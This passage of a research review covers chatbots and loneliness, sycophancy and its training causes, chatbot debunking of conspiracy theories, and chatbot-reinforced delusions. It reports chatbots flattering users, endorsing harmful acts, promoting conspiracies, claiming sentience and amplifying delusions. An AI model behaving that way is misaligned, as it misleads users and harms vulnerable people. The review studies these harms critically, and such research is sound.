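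The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day, though. In a week-long experiment, people talked to Jessie daily, and their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. A control group who only rated their loneliness each day scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five, roughly the same as Jessie's users scored before their sessions. Loneliness also gradually fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because the daily check-in itself felt caring.

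The 2024 working paper reported that the chatbot reduced loneliness over the course of a week. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), is more cautious, describing "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

### Two weeks of texting

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such moments reduce loneliness over time, in a preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, students in one group each texted a randomly chosen first-year student. A second group texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The remaining students wrote one sentence a day about their lives.

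Average scores on a loneliness questionnaire fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam and those who journaled, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the peer group's fall was statistically significant.

Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, which takes much more effort than writing one sentence. If anything, this difference should have favoured the chatbot. Sam clearly wasn't the remedy it was designed to be, although with only about 100 students per group, the trial could have missed a small benefit.

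Students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot, Sam, than after journaling, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the University of British Columbia's account of the trial. If the trial had measured only mood, the chatbot would have seemed effective.

Sam expressed more empathy than the peers did, so feeling heard can't fully explain the peers' advantage. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a peer, and Li suspects this is what was missing. With a chatbot, she told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back". Being useful to someone may help a person feel connected.

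A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend and, for example, invite you to a study group. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details to stay in touch. Very few of Sam's users kept chatting with it. The trial didn't randomly vary how much empathy students gave or whether they could meet, so it doesn't show which of these mattered.

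The comparison wasn't perfectly even, either. The student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have built some trust. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If Sam forgot what students had told it, such as that they had an exam coming up, it would have been a worse friend to them.

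### Other trials lasting several weeks

Other trials suggest the result wasn't unique to Sam. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or social health. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve a daily routine and typing on a screen, but provide no company.

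*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions of the chatbot seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the person. Other versions were cold and formal. The researchers measured social health by combining scales of loneliness and social connectedness.

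Right after a conversation, the warm versions improved people's moods slightly more than the cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10). Warmth therefore made almost no difference to loneliness over a month, although it had made a large difference in the 15-minute experiments. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so a benefit shared by the warm and cold versions would not show up in this comparison.

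Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether the chatbot could remember previous conversations, but this had no effect on social health. If Sam could not remember earlier conversations, that is therefore less likely to explain why it failed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also detected no significant effects when they varied the voice and subject of conversations over four weeks.

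The main exception is the Mindsurf trial in Mexico, in which women came to feel less isolated. But the app also changed their habits, so the benefit may not have come from the app's company.

### A year of surveys

The longest study followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed them up to four times, four months apart. Each time, roughly 26% to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included companionship, regular conversation and advice on life decisions.

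People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. People who increased their use also tended to report more isolation four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He said the pattern suggested a negative feedback loop but warned against calling it a spiral.

The finding depends on how one measures loneliness. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question about how isolated people had felt from others. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn attributes this to social connection being more stable and therefore harder to shift, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. A single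 question can also give more erratic results than a full scale. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution.

Repeated surveys are better than a single one because they show which change came first, but the first change didn't necessarily cause the second. For example, a woman's closest friend might fall ill in March. By summer the woman is talking to a chatbot most nights, and by autumn she has stopped going out because her friend used to arrange things. The surveys would show more chatbot use followed by more isolation, even if the chatbot had been the best part of her week.

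Folk and Dunn tried to reduce this problem by asking about major life events, including moving house, a breakup, a new relationship and becoming a parent (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). But their list could not cover everything that makes people lonely. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have been lonelier or less lonely than the rest.

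*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the companion platform Character.AI, has similar limits. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers read this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But all three measures in this analysis come from the same follow-up survey, so people may equally have turned to chatbots because they already had little company. The study also measured general well-being rather than loneliness specifically.

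### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the causal effect of chatbot use by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages.

People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). They also saw more people in person, and they didn't spend significantly more or less time working. Two weeks after the experiment, when they were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state didn't change significantly at either point. In the texting trial, by contrast, Sam improved mood without reducing loneliness.

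Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI removes small reasons to talk to people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Of the answers to a written question at the end of the study, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have got from AI.

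The effect is very small. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, so some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this. Even if the effect is real, it mostly applies to people who had someone else to ask.

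### People with nobody to text

The case for chatbots is strongest for people who have few alternatives. Peers are usually asleep at 3 a.m., and someone has to organise the pairing. First-year students also have many possible friends nearby, unlike a housebound widow. Dunn, the senior author of the texting trial, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She told UBC that companion chatbots could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

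Petrova notes that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which may have left Sam little room to help. But students in the same trial who texted a peer did improve, so there was some room. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that the loneliest people benefited most in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. This is encouraging, although people who start at a low point often improve anyway.

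Chatbots could also be riskier for isolated people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. This is only a correlation, and Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Newer chatbots hold better conversations and might reduce loneliness more. But the original Jessie eased loneliness within minutes on an even older model, and Sam was already more empathic than the students' peers. If what's missing is being able to help someone or meet them for lunch, a more capable model won't necessarily provide it.

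Chatbots might do more for isolated people by helping them approach others. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others used an AI for an unrelated task. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Preparing with pen and paper might have worked as well, but the benefit extended to what people did after the chat. The result suggests that the debtor would be more likely to tell his wife if he first worked out with a chatbot how to begin.

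For people with no one to text, it is more useful to compare a chatbot with whatever would otherwise fill their time, such as the radio, than with a friendly peer they don't have. Researchers could recruit housebound people who rarely speak to anyone and randomly assign them to a current chatbot with a memory or to the same amount of time with radio programmes. A third group could get phone calls from trained volunteers, since De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme of ten-minute calls that reduced loneliness.

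Such a trial would need about 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers should measure loneliness when participants haven't just been chatting, and again a month after removing the chatbot from a randomly chosen half of its users. If loneliness returned only in that half, the chatbot would be helping people for as long as they had it. That would not be enough to support the third premise, but it would still matter a good deal to someone who could keep the chatbot.

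## How agreement from a chatbot strengthens a user's existing views

The fourth premise was that a chatbot doesn't create a new constraint that cancels the gain. Becoming more certain of a mistaken view would be such a constraint. For example, the debtor might type that he hid the debts to protect his wife, and the chatbot might reply that this shows how much he loves her. He would probably feel better but also have one more reason not to tell her.

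In experiments, chatbots that take the user's side make people more certain that they are right. But chatbots can also weaken strongly held beliefs. The effect seems to depend less on how warm a chatbot sounds than on whether it raises points against the user's view.

### Sycophancy and warranted support

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this isn't warranted. Early research mostly covered agreement with false factual claims, which is easy to check, as when a chatbot gives way to a user who insists that Nice is the capital of France. One such test, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer as the user's objections escalate from simple disagreement to a rebuttal with a citation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval alongside tests for echoing the user's opinions and for protecting the user's self-image.

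*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines "social sycophancy" as affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image. In its example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them, and there is no fact to check it against.

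Reassurance isn't always sycophantic. A woman whose father died of a stroke in his sleep may believe she killed him by not phoning that evening. A chatbot that tells her she isn't to blame is comforting her with the truth. If it agreed that she was to blame, it would be deferring to a false claim, which is factual sycophancy even though it doesn't flatter her. But the same reassurance would be sycophantic if her father had phoned her for help and she had ignored him.

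Whether an agreeable or kind reply is sycophantic depends on whether the facts support it, and a chatbot usually has only the user's account of them. That account may leave out mitigating facts when users blame themselves, or their own faults when they blame others.

Gushing is also an unreliable sign of sycophancy, because a chatbot can calmly tell users only what they want to hear. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots far higher than others on uncritical agreement (d = 2.17) and obsequiousness (d = 1.85), but only moderately higher on excitement (d = 0.46).

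### How training rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly by having a model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the scores come from human raters or from software that predicts their ratings. People often like being agreed with, so answers that agree with the user can score higher than equally good ones that don't.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical model of such ratings, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55 ÷ 45. Training then changes the odds of the agreeable answer as follows:

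new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

Here β controls how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it will end up giving the agreeable one about 88% of the time. This idealised example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

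The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update partly because the small group of users who tried it liked it, though users' approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that makes them like a chatbot more.

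Human ratings may not fully explain sycophancy. When reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases it, it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the method of optimising for it, or both, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which tracks sycophancy through successive stages of training, challenges the usual explanation that human ratings are to blame. Developers have also sometimes chosen flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, has said that a chatbot was deliberately trained to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

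### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 questions and statements. They used a language model, checked against human raters, to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action.

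| What the user wrote | Number of items | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Forum posts about conflicts in which readers had judged the poster wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the 48-point gap on general advice and the 51% and 47% in the other two rows. On general advice, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

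The rates leave out most replies, because most took no clear position. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies about potentially harmful actions took an explicit position, so it would have explicitly endorsed the action in about one in ten of all its replies. That is far less than 47%, but still worrying when a user plans, for example, to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

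The forum posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up. The Decoder reports endorsement rates on these posts of 18% for Gemini, 76% for DeepSeek and 79% for Qwen.

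### Whether forum verdicts are a fair standard

In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University and a reply from Cheng and colleagues. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepted the main findings but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng argued that people also flatter each other, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, according to passages quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). A friend might well be less critical than those commenters.

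Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict for comparison because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider. The results also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They acknowledged that it is still an open question whether chatbots are more sycophantic than close friends.

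The forum test also cannot separate flattery from poor judgement, because it included only posts in which readers had judged the poster wrong. The human endorsement rate was therefore zero by design, and every disagreement with the forum counted as siding with the user. A model that answered at random would have scored 50%, almost exactly the average. To distinguish the two, a test also needs posts in which readers sided with the poster. A sycophantic model would endorse nearly everyone, while a merely inaccurate one would also condemn many people whom the forum had cleared.

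The models seem to lean towards the user, because random errors wouldn't produce an 87% endorsement rate on the general advice questions, where people endorsed 39%. The forum is therefore a reasonable standard for a neutral second opinion, which many people want from a chatbot, but the 51% figure is an imprecise measure of flattery.

### How sycophantic the models of late 2026 are

Many newer models are still often sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark published in September, tested eight of them on 390 scenarios in which agreement would be unwarranted. With an ordinary prompt, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed in roughly half of the scenarios or more. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed in 27.4% of them.

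Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut these failures sharply, to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the benchmark also has 110 scenarios in which the user deserves support, as the grieving woman does, and all eight models failed more of these after the same instruction. The table shows the five models with a statistically significant increase.

| Model | Failed to give warranted support, ordinary prompt | Failed to give warranted support, told to put accuracy first |
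|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |

Instructing a chatbot to be accurate could therefore make it better for the debtor but worse for the grieving woman. Grok's low sycophancy score also looks less impressive, because Grok already failed to give warranted support in about a quarter of cases.

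Models' rankings depend heavily on the test. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and more capable models generally reversed less often. Gemini did best on this test and on the forum posts, but a later version did worst on FIGS. Keeping to a stated position and not flattering someone are probably different skills.

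Benchmarks may also not reflect what ordinary users see, because researchers often test models through an API, a direct connection for software, rather than through the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two for recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that social sycophancy differed between them.

Chatbots don't seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no such trend.

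### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts based on forum posts in which readers had judged the poster wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

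The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
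| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. But a full point is a large shift for one conversation. In their letters to the other person, about 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

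People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only taken their side. In the experiment that varied the stated source, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

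A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference either, although they trusted it less than when they thought a person had written it. Warnings may not help much either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a paper by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues that, according to its title, found that warning labels change how people see sycophantic AI but not how much it influences them.

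If warmth isn't what distorts people's judgement, as the result on tone suggests, designers can build a chatbot that is kind to the debtor and still asks how his wife would feel about another year of secrecy. Sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be a large part of how they distort judgement.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without that group, the critical chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves, and the sycophantic one may have left them roughly where they started. But the sycophantic chatbot in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the comparison still shows what people lose by consulting a typical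 chatbot instead of a critical one.

The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict. Some participants may have been in the right and so had less to apologise for. The study measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone made amends.

### Political attitudes and everyday decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, challenged it or had no special instructions, while a comparison group chatted about cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

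Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged those attitudes made them less so. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so they were poor judges of chatbot bias.

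The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts shifted attitudes most, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) had a similar result for ranked-choice voting, a policy that few people know well. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes, and a sycophantic tone affected them less. These results may help explain why the amount of praise wasn't linked to worse outcomes in the career-reflection trial.

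Ordinary chatbots may harden users' views less than these experiments suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Attitudes hardened only when the researchers told a chatbot to take the user's side.

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment that, unlike the one by Cheng and colleagues, included people who decided without a chatbot. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to give away or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

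The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone, which suggests that the chatbot didn't harden their views. The more sycophantic chatbot brought users together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

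The information in the chatbot's advice seems to explain the result. Even slanted advice included facts and arguments people hadn't considered, and choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, which would explain why regular AI users moved further towards the middle than infrequent users.

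People also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that endorsed them, but the alternative was one that disapproved of them, so the two findings don't conflict. People may want validation only up to a point, which would give companies less reason to keep increasing it.

However, dividing money in an experiment doesn't threaten a person's self-image the way a family quarrel can. The chatbot also had useful information about the tasks, such as how to update a probability, but it has no comparable information about what the debtor's wife thinks.

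### Changing minds about conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can lead people to reconsider a firmly held view comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. They gave each explanation to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to talk the person out of the belief over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

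In one experiment, participants' belief in their theory, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (d = 1.15). In another, it fell by 12.3 points more (d = 0.79). In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The drop hadn't faded two months later, while most effects of a single conversation fade much sooner. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

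These people were hardly looking for someone to agree with their doubts, since they had almost none. To find out why they listened, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) ran two later experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in the first experiment.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
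|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to users as a debate | 11.9 |
| Users told the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other versions may have differed a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than others.

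The second experiment replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full dialogue and 1.4 after a control conversation about something else. Relative to that control conversation, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect. As in the trials of written forms and workbooks, most of the benefit didn't require a conversation, although here an AI still had to write the message.

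The effect is smaller when less evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about seven points more than in the control groups (d = 0.38 and 0.37). After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts and more often asked questions and argued for waiting until more was known. The evidence was mixed on whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories.

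Chatbots can also strengthen false beliefs with factual claims, including invented ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, telling chatbots to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. Standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. People rated the chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

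When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, but its ability to debunk them hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. People who had been misled gave up the new belief after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

### When the chatbot has only one side of the story

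These experiments suggest that people become more open to changing a view when a chatbot gives them accurate information that counts against it, and more fixed in the view when the chatbot only supports it. Disagreement alone isn't enough, as the results for the chatbot without evidence showed. A chatbot can agree with much of what a user says and still change their mind, as long as it mentions what they have overlooked.

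A chatbot can challenge a user's mistaken views much more easily on public questions than on private ones. It can explain why the moon landings were real because its training data contains plenty of evidence about them. When a user describes a quarrel with her sister, its only information is what she has written. It could therefore reinforce a one-sided account without stating anything false.

Telling chatbots to be more critical doesn't solve this problem. The critical chatbot in the live-chat experiment made people more willing to apologise, but it would have done the same to someone who had nothing to apologise for. A critical chatbot could seriously harm the grieving woman. A safer chatbot would ask how the other person would describe what happened and make clear that it has heard only one account. The debtor might then realise that he has been deciding for his wife what she can bear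 to know.

Researchers could test this by recruiting both people in a conflict and collecting each one's account separately. They could randomly assign one person in each pair to a chatbot that takes their side, a chatbot that asks about the other person's view, or ten minutes of writing about the conflict. That person would then guess what the other had written. Comparing the guesses with the actual accounts would show whether talking to a chatbot had helped people understand the conflict or had only changed how sure they were of themselves.

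## Delusions, suicidal crises and the safeguards against them

A chatbot that takes someone's side in a family quarrel may keep them from reconciling. If the person believes that colleagues are plotting against them, or is thinking about suicide, the same agreeableness could do far more damage. These are the most serious ways the fourth premise could fail, and they are hard to study because they are rare and researchers can't ethically try to cause them.

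There is fairly good evidence that chatbots have made some people's delusions worse, but it is much less clear that they can make a healthy person psychotic.

### What "AI psychosis" means

The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. A person might be certain that the police are following them, or that they are a prophet. A false belief isn't necessarily a delusion. Many believers in conspiracy theories became less sure of them after about eight minutes of evidence from a chatbot, and a delusion would be unlikely to weaken so quickly. Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur alongside symptoms such as hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning.

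"AI psychosis" comes from newspaper headlines and isn't a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation* describes the similar term "AI-associated psychosis" as a label for psychotic symptoms, particularly delusions, that begin or worsen while someone is using chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a particular illness. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) adds that the diagnosis is unknown in most of the reported cases. The diagnosis matters because mania, drug use and schizophrenia can all cause grandiose delusions but need different treatment.

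### How a belief could grow in conversation

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user and a chatbot can strengthen a false belief together. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Suppose an employee notices that his team has gone to lunch without him. The loop would then run as follows:

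1. He asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are excluding him. Its training has rewarded agreement, so it replies that his suspicion makes sense.
2. He takes this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider, although the chatbot knows only what he has told it.
3. Now more suspicious, he comes back with further evidence, such as a colleague who closed her laptop as he walked past.
4. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. His growing certainty and its own earlier agreement both make another supportive reply more likely.

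He may also confide in the chatbot instead of his colleagues, and so never learn that they simply forgot to ask him. Dohnány and colleagues think the risk is higher for people who are isolated, or who have a condition that leads them to form firm beliefs on little evidence, as psychosis often does.

They tested the idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with different levels of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in about 300 ten-turn conversations. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But a language model playing a paranoid person is a poor guide to how real people change their minds. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulations can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would start such a loop.

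In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model classified about 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots merely echoed users (p < 0.001).

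The model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + the sum of β × z for each source of influence

Here z rises with every delusional message from that source and then decays, and β is the strength of the effect. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in messages from whoever is influenced | Average contribution to the log-odds |
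|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on user's later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on chatbot's later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but their influence faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier delusional replies had the largest average influence, roughly tripling the odds of another. If that is right, reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because a chatbot must also be able to recover after a bad reply. Starting a new conversation might help, but some users worked around that. Moore and colleagues, who studied largely the same logs, describe a user who pasted a ritual message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's old personality.

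In these logs, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, for example by calling an idea worth billions. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

The analysis by Mehta and colleagues doesn't prove that the chatbots' replies changed what people believed. A sleepless night could make a user more deluded and also lead the conversation to subjects on which the chatbot writes nonsense. With so many messages, even a weak link would be statistically significant. The participants had come forward because they felt chatbots had harmed them, so we can't use their logs to estimate how often such loops happen.

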